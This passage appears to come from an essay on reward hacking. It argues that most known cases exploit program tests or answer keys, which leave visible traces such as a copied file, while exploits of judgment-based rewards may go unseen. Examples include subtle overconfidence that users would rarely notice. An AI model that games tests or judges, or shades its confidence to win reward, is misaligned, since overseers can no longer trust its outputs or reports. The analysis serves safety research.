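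Most of these cases involve program checks or answer keys, which is poor evidence that judgment-based rewards are safer. Many of the agents were working on software, which is usually scored with tests. Their exploits also tend to leave evidence that people can recognise, such as a copied file, while exploits of a judge may leave nothing so obvious. The goblins were easy for users to notice, but a model that had learned to sound slightly more confident than it should would be much less likely to be noticed.
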